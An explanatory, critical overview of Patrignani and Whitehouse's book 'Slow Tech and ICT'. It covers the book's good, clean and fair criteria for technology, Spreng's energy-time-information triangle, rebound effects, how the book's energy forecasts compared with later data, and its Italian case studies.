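# "Slow Tech and ICT" (2018) by Norberto Patrignani and Diane Whitehouse

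## What is the book, and where did it come from?

*Slow Tech and ICT* (2018) is a short book by Norberto Patrignani and Diane Whitehouse on the ethics of information and communication technology (ICT), meaning computers, networks, software and the industry that makes and runs them. Patrignani and Whitehouse apply the Slow Food movement's criteria for food, that it be good, clean and fair, to ICT. They call ICT good if it is human-centred, clean if it is environmentally sustainable from mining to disposal, and fair if it respects the rights of workers throughout its supply chain. They use "Slow Tech" to mean both technology that meets all three criteria and the reflection needed to design it.

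Palgrave Macmillan released the e-book on 29 November 2017 and the hardcover on 8 February 2018, so catalogues give both years. The book has nine chapters and 148 pages, and it belongs to Palgrave Pivot, a series for works longer than a journal article and shorter than the usual monograph. The publisher files it under business and management and recommends it to "forward-thinking businesses". This classification is slightly odd because the book starts from a food movement and a complaint about speed.

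Patrignani teaches computer ethics, the study of the moral questions that computing raises, at the Politecnico di Torino. He also lectures at the Università Cattolica del Sacro Cuore, serves the European Commission as an ethics expert and advises the Loccioni Group, an Italian company whose hospital robot he and Whitehouse used as a case study in 2013. Whitehouse is a founding partner of the Castlegate Consultancy in Malton, England, and works on research and policy in digital health. Patrignani represents Italy on the computers and society committee of the International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP), an umbrella body for national computing societies, and Whitehouse co-chairs IFIP's health informatics committee. They developed the idea of Slow Tech mostly at a distance, meeting three or four times a year.

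### Slow Food and its three tests

Carlo Petrini started Slow Food in 1986 in Bra, a small town in Piedmont, as Patrignani (2010) recounts in *Počasna tehnologija (Slow Tech)*. Petrini wanted to resist fast food and defend local farming, seeds, animals and recipes. The international organisation dates from 1989, and by 2010 it had members in more than 130 countries.

In their 2013 conference paper *Slow Tech*, Patrignani and Whitehouse set out Petrini's tests for food. Good food is a pleasure to eat, and Petrini looks for it in local traditions and old recipes handed down by word of mouth. Clean food is produced in ways that respect the environment and promote biodiversity. Fair food respects the rights of farmers, and Patrignani and Whitehouse take this to include decent pay for small producers and prices that consumers can afford.

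The scope of the tests carries over best to computing. They cover the whole chain from field to plate, so a delicious tomato can still fail if the grower poisoned a river or underpaid the pickers. A phone that pleases its owner can fail in the same way. The first test is harder to apply to computing, because an eater can judge taste in one bite and there is no obvious equivalent for a hospital records system. Patrignani and Whitehouse do ask whether using a computer could be as enjoyable as a good meal, but they soon turn to a more concrete standard, design that takes account of human limits such as forgetting, distraction and old age.

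### From a manifesto to a book

Patrignani was promoting slow tech before his partnership with Whitehouse began. In May 2010 he presented a "manifesto" for it at a conference in Maribor, Slovenia, on converging technologies, meaning the merger of computing with biotechnology, nanotechnology and neuroscience. In *Where Ethics and Technology Collide*, CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service, reported a broader complaint raised at the conference that development projects generally neglect ethics until the technology is already in use. A Slovenian journal printed Patrignani's text in translation later that year.

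Patrignani wrote that he objected to the pace of automation and its consequences for people and the planet, not to automation itself. He distinguished himself from the Luddites, the English workers who rose against automated looms in 1812. Slow Food was already his model, but he did not yet use its three tests. He took his headings from Alexander Langer, an Italian journalist and politician who had turned the Olympic motto "faster, higher, stronger" into "slower, deeper, sweeter".

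Patrignani showed what the reversal means for a designer with the example of a computer system that looks after an elderly person at home:

- An engineer might pick the fastest protocol for messages between the home and the control centre. Someone who moves and speaks slowly will find it frustrating, and a slower protocol works better.
- "Higher" design relies on superficial profiles of its users and so produces interfaces that ignore what a particular person can do. Deeper design starts from a detailed profile and fits the interface to it.
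- "Stronger" design leaves the person under constant monitoring. The gentler version has an off switch, and with it a right to be left alone.

It is a good example, partly because it makes slowness a design choice that an engineer could make in ordinary work. But the second point requires a detailed profile, which should worry a designer given the privacy concern in the third point. Patrignani does not address this tension.

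Whitehouse joined for the 2013 paper, which the two presented in Kolding, Denmark, at ETHICOMP, a conference series on the social and ethical impact of ICT. In a 2019 article, also titled *Slow Tech*, they call it their first article on the subject. The 2013 paper uses Petrini's tests of good, clean and fair as its framework and moves Langer's three words to the closing discussion, as dimensions to explore later. This seems a bigger change than they present it as. "Slower, deeper, sweeter" mostly describes the user's experience of a system. Patrignani had written about electronic waste and the health of chip workers in 2010, but neither fit naturally under his headings, whereas Petrini's tests give each its own place.

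A second paper, *From Slow Food to Slow Tech*, followed in Prague that July, and then a series of journal articles. In the first article, *Slow Tech* (2014), subtitled "a quest for good, clean and fair ICT", Patrignani and Whitehouse present Slow Tech as a new paradigm for design and call on universities to teach computing students about the social and ethical side of their work. At an IFIP conference in Turku, Finland, in the summer of 2014, they presented *Computers, Time and Speed*, which has five case studies, two from the United States. Another Turku paper grew into *Slow tech* (2015), an article on joining computer ethics to business ethics. That same year they published *The clean side of Slow Tech*, an overview of the environmental part.

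In Kolding, Patrignani and Whitehouse had compared Slow Tech to a compass and a new pair of glasses, and had warned against treating it as a formal checklist. Two years later, they offered a checklist in another article, *Slow Tech* (August 2015), subtitled "a roadmap for a good, clean and fair ICT". The two positions are compatible, since a list of things for companies and universities to do is different from a form that certifies a product. But Patrignani and Whitehouse had evidently become more concerned with readers who wanted to know what to do next.

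The Kolding paper also lists a forthcoming work by the pair, *Slow Tech. A Manifesto for Human-Centred Information Technology*, which was probably an early form of the book. By 2017 they were calling it an "approach" instead of a manifesto.

### Chapter 1: other slow technologies

Patrignani and Whitehouse did not coin the phrase. In the opening chapter, *Introduction*, they place their idea among other "slow" movements and name three earlier uses of the term in technology.

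The oldest comes from the Swedish design researchers Lars Hallnäs and Johan Redström, who published *Slow Technology* in 2001. They wanted devices that give people moments of reflection and mental rest, whereas most design aims to get tasks done efficiently. Kopomaa (2007) wrote about how mobile phones affect culture and social life. In *Slow-Tech: Manifesto for an Over-Wound World* (2009), Price argued that modern products have too little resilience.

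Hallnäs and Redström are the easiest to confuse with Patrignani and Whitehouse, because both pairs write a lot about reflection. Hallnäs and Redström want the user to reflect while with a particular object, whereas Patrignani and Whitehouse want designers, companies, policy makers and users to reflect on a product's entire life, including mining and disposal. A device could be very restful to use and still fail their second and third tests completely. Price's concern with products that break is closer to the clean test, which favours equipment that lasts, but it has no obvious bearing on factory conditions.

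These predecessors probably had little influence on Patrignani and Whitehouse. Neither Patrignani's 2010 article nor the Kolding paper cites any of the three, and the pair had settled on "good, clean and fair" by then.

### Chapter 2: the four pneumatophores

The second chapter is called *Pneumatophores*, Patrignani and Whitehouse's name for the four people whose thinking they regard as foundational to their own. The New York Botanical Garden's glossary defines a pneumatophore as an upright breathing root that grows into the air from plants in wet habitats such as mangrove swamps. The metaphor is presumably that these people give an idea air, as the roots do for a plant standing in mud. The chapter's abstract gives each person only a clause, and most of the detail about them comes from the pair's articles.

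Petrini contributes the three tests and the habit of looking at a whole chain of production.

Langer contributes the reversed motto and perhaps a more useful point about tactics. The chapter's references include a talk of his whose Italian title translates as "Ecological conversion can take hold only if it appears socially desirable". In other words, people will not accept a greener life that they experience only as a loss. This helps explain why Patrignani and Whitehouse talk so much about pleasure and well-being rather than prohibitions. The references also include Marinetti's 1909 Futurist manifesto, which praises speed and machines, most likely as an example of the view Langer opposed.

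René von Schomberg, a European civil servant, is the only one of the four who does not appear in the 2010 article. He works on responsible research and innovation, a European policy approach under which researchers and society should steer innovation together from an early stage. Patrignani and Whitehouse take from him the criteria that ICT be socially desirable, environmentally sustainable and ethically acceptable. These criteria match good, clean and fair fairly well, and they gave the pair terms for addressing EU policymakers that a food movement could not provide.

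Joseph Weizenbaum was a computer scientist at MIT who became a sharp critic of his field. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, and in 1976 he published *Computer Power and Human Reason*. In 2019, Patrignani and Whitehouse quoted a line from the book in which Weizenbaum asks "whether it is appropriate to delegate this hitherto - human function to a machine", rather than whether a machine can perform it. The two questions are easily confused, but progress in engineering settles only whether the machine can perform the function.

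Weizenbaum's question is most useful before anyone has built the system, when it is still easy to decide not to delegate. Patrignani and Whitehouse want ethics to enter at this stage, an approach they call proactive computer ethics. Their interest in time also comes from him. In a lecture in January 1991, on receiving a prize in Namur, Weizenbaum said that the key issue is control over time, because important decisions need more time than the rhythm of computers allows. Patrignani opened the 2010 article with this remark.

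It is a little surprising that the philosopher Deborah Johnson is not among the roots of Slow Tech, because she could have been a fifth. In 2019 Patrignani and Whitehouse started from her view that computers are socio-technical systems, meaning technology together with the people, rules and institutions that shape it and are shaped by it. If she is right, designers are never handling a neutral tool, and the rest of Slow Tech can build on that.

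### Chapters 3 to 9

Judging by their titles, Chapters 3 to 5 are about speed and limits. Chapter 3 is *Speed Limits in Cyberspace*. Chapter 4, *Stories about Speed and Time*, has the same theme as the Turku paper with its five cases, and may well draw on that paper. Chapter 5 is *Information: Environmental and Human Limits*. The publisher describes the book's limits as moral and "equitable" as well as environmental.

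Chapter 6, *The Beginning of a New Renaissance in ICT*, is the book's historical chapter. According to its abstract, it traces computing from its early days through the Second World War and then through the periods of host computers, personal computers and the cloud. It also traces the history of computer ethics, which Patrignani and Whitehouse date from the late 1950s and see turning towards design in their own time. The chapter ends with responsible research and innovation and a simple model of it.

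Chapter 7, *Slow Tech: A Good, Clean, and Fair ICT*, covers the three tests and has nearly the same title as the Kolding paper. Chapter 8, *Applying Slow Tech in Real Life*, is about practice. The publisher promises principles for "real-life business settings", and the 2015 articles on the roadmap and on business ethics cover similar topics. Readers who want the core of the proposal could start with these two chapters and then return to the earlier ones.

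Chapter 9, *Energy, Time and Information: a Long-term View of ICT*, ends the book with an idea from the energy researcher Daniel Spreng. According to the chapter's abstract, technology drew first on energy and then on information, and both are now at their limits, which leaves time, and people can choose to take more of it.

Patrignani and Whitehouse extend their long view to dates by writing years with five digits. They date the start of Slow Food to the "mid-01980s" and the turn to proactive ethics to "02017". The extra zero is a practice of the Long Now Foundation, a Californian organisation that promotes thinking on a scale of ten thousand years and appears in the references to chapter 6. It keeps dates in order after the year 9999. The book's reference lists use four-digit years.

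## Why does the book say that computing should slow down?

Patrignani and Whitehouse think that computing should slow down because it is running into the limits of the planet and of people. Chapter 9 takes this position openly, according to its abstract, but the reasoning is easier to follow in their articles. Put in order, it goes roughly like this:

1. The planet has limits.
2. Human attention and time have limits.
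3. ICT, as companies now develop it, presses on both.
4. Technology is not neutral, so designers and society can choose to develop it differently.
5. People should therefore choose its pace and direction deliberately.

Hardly anyone would dispute the first two statements. People disagree about how much ICT strains these limits and whether slowing down is the remedy.

### Limits of the planet and of people

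The environmental argument starts from *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report to the Club of Rome, an international group concerned with long-term global problems. Donella Meadows and colleagues ran a computer model of the world and concluded that population and industry could not grow indefinitely on a finite planet. In 2019 Patrignani and Whitehouse called the report groundbreaking but noted that it does not consider ICT. They had complained in 2013 that people gave computing a "free pass" because they assumed it was good by definition.

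In *The Challenge of ICT Long-Term Sustainability*, Patrignani (2017) used smartphones as physical evidence. Manufacturers had made 7.1 billion of them since 2007, using around 700 terawatt-hours (TWh) of energy, more than twice the electricity Italy consumed in 2016. Spread over ten years, however, that is about 70 TWh a year, well under 1% of the world's electricity. He also put the remaining reserves of indium, a metal used in screens, at 14 years. Such estimates change with prices and exploration, so they are weak evidence of a hard limit.

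The human side of the argument is about information overload. Patrignani and Kavathatzopoulos (2012), in *Is the Post-Turing ICT Sustainable?*, argued that minds have limited bandwidth and need periods of silence. They worried mostly about autonomy, because someone who never stops receiving messages has no time to question them or interpret them independently, and becomes easy to manipulate. In the 2013 paper, Patrignani and Whitehouse added a survey in which only 1% of organisations had days or times without email. This shows that employers rarely restrict email, but it doesn't show that email harms anyone. The human side of the argument is plausible, but it rests much more on observation and philosophy than on measurement.

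### Technology is not neutral

Limits alone would not justify telling designers to do anything, because if technology developed along a fixed path, people could only adapt to it. The argument therefore relies heavily on Deborah Johnson's work, which holds that people can shape how technology develops.

Patrignani and Whitehouse contrast Johnson with James Moor, another philosopher who helped to define computer ethics in 1985. Moor thought that computers create situations for which society has no rules yet, and that ethics should fill this "policy vacuum" after the technology arrives. Johnson thought that a computer system already contains people's values and choices when it arrives. Patrignani and Whitehouse conclude that computer professionals have the opportunity and the responsibility to question the premises of a design.

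However, designers can't necessarily set the pace of a whole industry. Patrignani and Kavathatzopoulos wrote that the networked world emerges "by itself and by chance" and that nobody explicitly designed it. The pace also depends on investment. Five large technology companies made more than $400 billion of capital investments in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's release *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. An engineer at one of them can make a product more considerate, but has very little say over how fast the company builds. Patrignani and Whitehouse seem to recognise this, since they give the responsibility to users, companies and policymakers together. Chapter 6 ends with a proposal for how such groups could share it.

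### From the history of computing to responsible innovation

Chapter 6 describes three periods of computing, which differ mainly in where the computing is done. In host computing, many people shared a central machine. In personal computing, people had their own machines. With cloud computing, much of the work moved back to remote data centres.

The 2012 paper describes how computing changed, beginning with Alan Turing's theoretical machine of 1937, a single device that read and wrote symbols. Communication between machines came with ARPANET, the ancestor of the internet, in 1969, and by 2011 there were as many networked devices as people. The cloud then let people use computers without owning them, which Patrignani and Kavathatzopoulos thought would increase the risk of monopoly and of customers becoming locked in to a supplier. This history supports the argument about choice, because computing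 has already changed its basic organisation twice and there is no reason to treat the present arrangement as final.

Patrignani and Whitehouse regard Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician, as the founder of computer ethics. He published his warnings about automation and unemployment in 1950, although the chapter's parallel history of the field starts in the late 1950s. Weizenbaum's question about delegation followed in the 1970s, and computer ethics became an official discipline in the 1980s. Later, Donald Gotterbarn studied the daily practice of computer professionals, and Simon Rogerson studied the ethics of managing software projects.

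Proactive computer ethics continues this move from commenting on computers towards helping to make them. Responsible research and innovation involves companies, public bodies and citizens as well as professionals.

Steering a technology early is difficult. The chapter's references include *The Social Control of Technology* by David Collingridge, who described a dilemma: early on, people cannot foresee a technology's effects well enough to control it, and by the time they can, it is too entrenched to change easily. Proactive ethics means acting early, and therefore on poor information. Inviting more people into the discussion may help them notice more risks, but they still cannot know how millions of people will use a product ten years later.

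### Spreng's triangle

Chapter 9 draws on the work of Daniel Spreng of ETH Zurich to look for a way out of the limits. In the 1970s, while thinking about how to conserve energy, Spreng reasoned that every job takes energy, time and information, and that using less energy requires more time, more information or both.

The trade-off between energy and time has some basis in physics. *Are the alternative energy strategies achievable*, an energy-planning paper from 1979, cites a report by Spreng for the idea and traces it to the thermodynamics of irreversible processes. Roughly, doing something faster wastes more energy as heat. According to Schneider Electric's *The triangle that explains AI’s energy problem* (2025), processing information without using any energy would take infinite time.

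Spreng drew the idea as an equilateral triangle with one side for each input. Every way of doing a job is a point inside it, and the distance from the point to a side gives the amount of that input. A point close to the energy side therefore stands for a method that uses little energy. In an equilateral triangle the three distances always add up to the height, so if the height is 1:

energy + time + information = 1

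If the energy term falls by 0.2, the time and information terms have to rise by a combined 0.2. But kilowatt-hours, hours and bits have no common unit, so the triangle can show only the mix of inputs, not the total energy a society uses.

Drying laundry works as an everyday example. These numbers are an illustration, not measurements, and assume a dryer that draws 1.5 kilowatts.

| Method | Energy | Time until dry | Information |
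| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dryer on a timer | 3 kWh | 2 hours | Almost none |
| Dryer with a moisture sensor | 2 kWh | 1 hour 20 minutes | How damp the clothes are |
| Clothes line | 0 kWh | 8 hours | A weather forecast |

The sensor replaces 1 kWh with information and also saves 40 minutes. The clothes line replaces all of the dryer's energy with time, so a household can still use it when it has no electricity to spare and there is no better sensor to buy. Chapter 9 applies this reasoning to civilisation, treating energy and information as being at their limits and time as the resource still available.

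But people are also short of time, according to the same argument. Patrignani quotes the sociologist Hartmut Rosa on the paradox that people have no time although they have gained more of it than they needed. The time a task takes is different from the time a person spends on it. The clothes take eight hours to dry, but their owner spends perhaps ten minutes on them. Waiting matters little if nobody has to attend to the task, so the case for slowness is strongest for jobs like an overnight backup and weakest where a person is sitting at the screen. Spreng's triangle does not by itself distinguish these two kinds of time, and he counted time as labour when he placed branches of industry in it.

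Spreng also had a different view of information. *An Annotated Bibliography of Conceptual Frameworks in ICT for Sustainability* (Hilty and Lohmann, 2013) quotes his 2001 conclusion that information technology could do things with much less energy or much faster. People had used it extensively for speed, while the energy saving "remains but potential". Spreng thought people still had information to use, but were using it for the wrong purpose and would continue to do so as long as time cost more than energy. This seems a better foundation for Slow Tech than the claim in chapter 9, because it explains why the industry keeps choosing speed.

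Schneider Electric warns that the framework does not apply directly to complex socio-technical systems, and Patrignani and Whitehouse say computers are such systems. Spreng himself applied it to factories and industries, so the warning may be too strict. Still, the triangle is probably best read here as an analogy. It shows that trading time for energy is possible, but not how much energy a society would save.

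### Does slower computing save energy?

Slower computing does not always use less energy. Aebischer and Hilty (2015), in *The Energy Demand of ICT*, report that a very large share of the electricity used by ICT goes to idling equipment. A machine that works slowly also has to stay on for longer. For example, a server that finished a job in one hour at 200 watts and then switched off would use 0.2 kWh, while the same server running at half speed for two hours at 140 watts would use 0.28 kWh.

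The best reply in Patrignani and Whitehouse's work is that the speed they mostly mean is how quickly people replace their devices. They wrote in 2013 that even the cleanest industry and the most efficient recycling could not cope with the growing speed of ICT consumption. They want people to replace devices less often, which is compatible with using fast chips. This is a good reply, but it makes the triangle less relevant to their argument, because the triangle is about how to carry out a single job.

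The rebound effect is a more serious problem for anyone who hopes that better engineering will be enough. It occurs when an efficiency gain leads to more use, which cancels some or all of the saving. Suppose the household in the laundry example dries three loads a week with the timer, using 9 kWh. After buying the dryer with the sensor, it finds drying so cheap and quick that it does five loads a week, using 10 kWh. Each load uses a third less energy, but the bill still goes up. Economists call this extreme case, in which total use rises, the Jevons paradox.

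Spreng's group found something similar in textile mills in the 1980s. Electronic controls let spinning mills run with smaller safety margins and therefore less cooling, which could have saved a huge amount of energy. But the electronics also let the machines run faster without breaking more yarn. The faster machines gave off more heat, and the mill used more energy overall. Computers elsewhere in the industry then helped firms respond faster to the market, which sped up fashion cycles and increased demand. Spreng (2015) also treated economic growth as part of the same interaction.

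The energy needed for one computer operation has halved about every 19 months since 1946, as Aebischer and Hilty note, yet by 2015 computing's total energy consumption was still rising. In *The belief in Moore's Law is undermining ICT climate action* (2024), Friday, Bremer and colleagues go further, calling unlimited efficiency gains "an engine of growth". The best evidence against this view comes from data centres, where efficiency nearly kept up with demand for most of the 2010s. In their 2021 review, *The real climate and transformative impact of ICT*, Freitag, Berners-Lee and colleagues cite estimates that data centres' electricity use rose only from 194 TWh in 2010 to 205 TWh in 2018, while the computing they did grew by 550%. Freitag and colleagues accept that nobody has proved the Jevons paradox for ICT, but think it risky to assume that the sector is exempt.

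Before the book came out, Patrignani responded to the efficiency argument by writing that closing the cycles of production, use and disposal is no longer enough, and that people also need to think about how fast those cycles turn. If use grows whenever efficiency improves, somebody has to restrain the growth, but that could be a legislator. Freitag and colleagues recommend a global limit on carbon, under which rebound could not raise total emissions and ICT could grow as fast as the limit allowed. For emissions alone, that looks more reliable than persuading people to slow down, but it would not address how ICT affects their attention.

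A designer might also object to the word "slow". The definition that Patrignani and Whitehouse repeat in 2019 applies the three tests over the long term but does not mention speed, so a very fast product could satisfy it. In 2013 they wrote only that Slow Tech could "eventually permit" a more leisurely pace, which suggests they hoped for slowness but did not require it.

The book's best defence of slowing down is Weizenbaum's point that important decisions need more time than computers allow. Collingridge's dilemma strengthens it, because introducing a technology gradually gives people a chance to learn about its effects before they depend on it. This is a decent argument for slower decisions and adoption, but it gives much less support to slower machines.

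### How the forecasts turned out

In 2019 Patrignani and Whitehouse repeated predictions that the ICT industry would emit more carbon dioxide than aviation and shipping by 2020, use 20% of the world's electricity by 2025 and cause 14% of total emissions by 2040.

These figures probably came too late for the book. The article takes them from press reports published in November and December 2017, whereas the web sources in the references to chapters 6 and 9 were accessed on 9 October. Patrignani's article from June 2017 is better evidence of what he believed while the book was in preparation. In it, he put data centres' consumption at 416 TWh in 2016, growing by 25% a year. He cited a report from June 2015, so the 2016 figure must have been a projection.

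Patrignani's figure for data centres' electricity use was far too high. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* estimates that they used around 415 TWh in 2024, or about 1.5% of the world's electricity, so they reached his figure eight years later than he said. Growth of 25% a year from his starting point would have meant about 3,100 TWh in 2025. They actually used 485 TWh that year, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, published in April 2026.

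The 20% forecast did no better, although it is awkward to check because the article switches between data centres and the whole ICT industry. Data centres used roughly 1.7% of the world's electricity in 2025, calculated from the IEA's totals and growth rates, so if the forecast was about data centres, it was nearly twelve times too high. ICT also includes networks and everyone's devices. For ICT to reach 20%, these would have had to use more than 5,000 TWh, over ten times as much as all the data centres, which is very hard to believe.

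AI accounts for much of the recent growth. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025, compared with 17% for all data centres, according to IEA analysis reported by Enlit, an energy trade publisher. If other data centres did not cut their consumption, these growth rates imply that AI-focused ones used at most about 210 TWh in 2025, or 43% of the data-centre total and 0.7% of the world's electricity. The IEA expects all data centres together to reach 950 TWh by 2030, around 3% of world demand, and AI-specific demand to triple, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*.

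The numbers were badly wrong, but the worry behind them has held up better. The energy needed for each AI task has recently fallen by at least a factor of ten a year, according to Enlit, yet total consumption has still risen. Demand might have grown without the efficiency gains, so this does not prove a rebound, but it does show that efficiency does little to limit total consumption when use grows this fast.

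The emissions forecasts are harder to judge. Friday and colleagues cite estimates from 2021 that put ICT's emissions about equal to those of global air travel, so the comparison with aviation was roughly right. As for the 14%, Freitag and colleagues estimate ICT's share in 2020 at 1.8–2.8%, or 2.1–3.9% with complete supply chains. Anders Andrae and Lotfi Belkhir, two researchers behind the higher projections, told Freitag's team that some of their own figures for 2020 had been too high. Yet if ICT's emissions stayed at their 2020 level while other sectors cut theirs in line with 1.5°C of warming, ICT would eventually account for more than a third of the total.

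## What do good, clean and fair require in practice?

The book's *Introduction* defines good, clean and fair briefly. In their articles, Patrignani and Whitehouse turn these definitions into lists of things a designer or a company could do, though the lists vary somewhat from one article to the next.

### Good ICT

To make ICT human-centred, designers have to start from a human need. Patrignani and Whitehouse gave their fullest list of demands in 2019. It includes:

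- Participatory design: the people who will use a system work on it with the designers, in joint teams.
- Privacy by design: people can find out what data a system holds about them, control how it uses the data, and delete it.
- Universal design: people with very different abilities can use the product, because it is simple, tolerates mistakes and takes little physical effort.
- Safety, especially where software plays a central role, because software is fragile.
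- Time offline: the product helps people use less ICT.

In Patrignani's 2010 example of the elderly person at home, the interface needed a detailed profile of its user. Meeting the privacy demand would partly solve this problem, since the system could store the profile in the house and let the person delete it. Companies would probably find time offline the hardest demand to accept, because many earn more the longer people look at a screen. France has approached this through law rather than product design, by giving employees of larger companies a right to negotiate hours when they need not check their email.

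Participatory design shows designers what users want, but users can want things that are bad for other people. In 2013 Patrignani and Whitehouse also asked for technology assessment, to reduce the risks of complex software. They gave beauty a "fundamental role", but it is not in the 2019 list.

### Clean ICT

Patrignani and Whitehouse distinguish clean ICT from green IT, which they think has focused on narrower questions such as how much power data centres use.

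Patrignani and Whitehouse report that making a one-gram memory chip takes 850 grams of chemicals and fossil fuels. They want manufacturers to reduce the need for mining by recycling materials and making devices that last. They also want devices to use little power, and that power to be renewable. Programmers can help, because the way they write software affects how much electricity a processor uses.

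Patrignani and Whitehouse want rich countries to stop exporting e-waste (discarded electronics) to Africa and south-east Asia. Their main example is Agbogbloshie, a dump in Accra, Ghana, which a 2013 report listed among the ten most polluted places in the world. The motive for the trade is money, since they say recycling costs ten times as much in the United States as in China.

By 2019, Patrignani and Whitehouse wanted legislators to bar new products from sale unless they are recyclable, repairable and come with a life-cycle assessment, an account of their environmental effects from raw material to waste. This is probably the toughest demand in Slow Tech, because good intentions would not be enough for a manufacturer to meet it.

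Repair matters a great deal for phones and similar devices. According to *The digital and the ecological transition* (2023), a report aimed at businesses, the manufacture of devices accounts for most of the environmental impact of digital technology. Here is a rough calculation with assumed figures. Suppose that making, shipping and disposing of a phone emits 60 kg of carbon dioxide, and that using it emits 5 kg a year. Then:

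emissions per year = 60 / years of use + 5

| Years of use | Manufacture and disposal (kg per year) | Use (kg per year) | Total (kg per year) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| 6 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| 12 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Doubling the phone's life from three years to six cuts its annual emissions by 40%. Replacing the battery during those six years would add 3 kg of emissions, or only half a kilogram a year. Doubling the phone's life again saves less, because manufacture is by then a smaller part of the total.

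Keeping equipment longer doesn't always reduce emissions, though. Suppose making a server emits 1,200 kg and each year of use emits another 1,000 kg. Over eight years it emits 9,200 kg. If its owner replaces it after four years with a model that uses 40% less electricity, the two machines together emit 8,800 kg over the same period. So longer life is a good default for phones, but data centre operators have to calculate whether replacing a machine would lower total emissions.

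### Fair ICT

The most serious abuses in the ICT supply chain are child and forced labour in mining, and unsafe or exhausting work in factories. In their roadmap article, Patrignani and Whitehouse argue that electronics are cheap only because workers' quality of life suffers.

Supply chains are long, and well-known companies often rely on others with worse practices. Patrignani and Whitehouse therefore want companies to check all their suppliers and take responsibility for how those suppliers behave. They also want companies to stop concealing who owns them and how their workers live.

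Patrignani and Whitehouse put a lot of trust in publicity. For example, they say a newspaper article about the people who make smartphones and tablets can start a public discussion and lead to factory inspections by an independent body. They cite the Fair Labor Association's report on Foxconn, a large electronics manufacturer. But Foxconn assembles products for famous brands that have a reputation to protect. Publicity is likely to work less well on a small mine whose ore passes through several traders before it reaches a factory.

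### The borders between the criteria

Open software and open hardware, which anyone may study and modify, have appeared under each of the three criteria at different times. In 2013 Patrignani and Whitehouse put them under fair ICT, because only the owner of a closed product can develop it further, whereas local firms can build a business on adapting and maintaining an open one. In the 2015 overview, openness helps make ICT clean, because devices are easier to repair when their parts have open interfaces. The 2019 article lists openness under good ICT.

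The book's *Introduction* defines fair ICT entirely by workers' rights and conditions, and its short definitions do not mention openness. The 2013 placement of openness under fair ICT no longer fits that definition, so openness had probably already moved to good ICT, where it appears in 2019. Child labour in mining also moved, from the article on clean ICT to the fair section of the 2019 article.

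This matters little to a designer who applies all three tests, but it would matter to anyone who wanted to score products on each test separately. A phone with open software, made in factories with terrible conditions, would get some credit for fairness under the 2013 definition and none under the 2019 one.

### Three Italian cases

All three case studies in the 2013 paper are Italian. Patrignani and Whitehouse explain that Slow Food comes from Italy and that one of them lives there and knows the examples well. In the book's *Introduction*, they promise many examples of people, companies and movements but do not name them, and the title of chapter 8, *Applying Slow Tech in Real Life*, does not identify them either. The 2013 cases are therefore better evidence of how the pair apply their tests than of what chapter 8 contains.

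Green@Hospital was a European pilot project that began in spring 2012 and aimed to cut hospitals' energy consumption by 20%. Its partners planned a web-based system to monitor and control equipment throughout a building, with software to find ways to use less energy. They were testing different parts of it at hospitals in Ancona, Barcelona, Granada and Chania. Patrignani and Whitehouse wrote about the project when it was about a year old, so they report the target but no measured savings. The case shows that ICT might help make other things cleaner, but not whether the ICT itself was clean, because they don't estimate the energy needed to make and run the system.

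The second case is the company of the industrialist Adriano Olivetti (1901–1960). Patrignani and Whitehouse admire him for combining profit and high technology with social responsibility and beauty. They mention the ELEA 9003, a transistor-based mainframe of 1959 designed by Ettore Sottsass; the P101, a desktop computer of 1965 designed by Mario Bellini; and an electronics centre by the architect Le Corbusier, which they date to 1962. The P101 and the electronics centre came after Olivetti's death, so they are evidence of the company's culture more than of his own decisions. All three are good examples of a technology company caring about beauty. The only evidence of fairness in the paper is Olivetti's reputation, and it includes nothing about wages, hours or suppliers.

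The third case is APOTECAchemo, a robot that Loccioni developed in 2010 with nurses and clinicians from several hospitals. A robotic arm measures out the ingredients of cancer drugs and prepares each patient's dose, and a barcode system tracks every stage. When staff prepare these drugs by hand, they can make dangerous mistakes and expose themselves to carcinogens. These risks make drug preparation an unusually easy case for Weizenbaum's question about which human functions people should delegate to a machine.

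Patrignani and Whitehouse say that many hospitals around the world use the robot, but they give no error rates or measurements of staff exposure, and much of their description comes from Loccioni's website. They still conclude that the robot is good, clean and fair. The argument for "good" is reasonable, because the robot has a clear purpose and its users helped to design it. They call it clean because Loccioni has a reputation for environmental care and won an environmental award, and fair because the company has a strong sense of social responsibility. These are facts about the company, and the paper does not discuss where the robot's materials come from, who makes its components or what happens to it when a hospital throws it away, although Slow Tech is supposed to address these questions.

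Patrignani also advises Loccioni, and the company's innovation director endorses *Slow Tech and ICT*. The 2013 paper says that Patrignani is familiar with the examples but doesn't mention an advisory role, which he may not have had yet. These ties are a reason for readers to want independent evidence about the robot, which the paper doesn't provide, though they don't show that the product is bad.

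It is also hard to see what is slow about the robot. Hospitals would presumably welcome a robot that prepared doses twice as fast with the same accuracy, and Patrignani and Whitehouse give no reason to object. If anything was slow, it was the development, in which engineers kept consulting the people who would use the machine. "Slow" here means roughly "careful", which is a good thing to ask of a hospital robot but has little to do with pace.

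### Cases about very long periods

*Computers, Time and Speed*, the 2014 conference paper, deals with time more directly. According to its abstract, Whitehouse and Patrignani use five cases to argue that speed is not always important or necessary. One is a mathematical model. Another comes from Onkalo in Finland, where engineers have dug a repository for spent nuclear fuel, and a third from Svalbard in Norway, presumably the vault that stores the world's crop seeds. The other two are American. The abstract does not identify them, but the Long Now Foundation's ten-thousand-year clock is an obvious candidate for one.

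Places like Onkalo, a nuclear waste repository, are much slower than a hospital robot in any ordinary sense, and they show that institutions can plan far beyond a product cycle. But a repository is not ICT. Its builders plan for millennia because the waste stays dangerous for that long, and a phone company has no comparable reason to do so. Neither set of cases includes an ordinary computer product that somebody deliberately made slower, with a measured benefit.

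Fairphone might have made a better main case. The roadmap article mentions the social enterprise as an early sign of fair trade in electronics, and the overview of clean ICT lists its phone among designs meant to be easier to repair. Patrignani and Whitehouse could have used this one product to illustrate both "clean" and "fair", and compared it with ordinary phones.

### How a company would use it

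A technology company usually handles business ethics through a corporate social responsibility (CSR) strategy, which covers things like suppliers, staff and the environment. Computer ethics is about how the company's products affect people. A company can easily do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a phone maker might fund schools and run its offices on solar power while selling a phone that nobody can repair, with software that keeps its owner awake at night.

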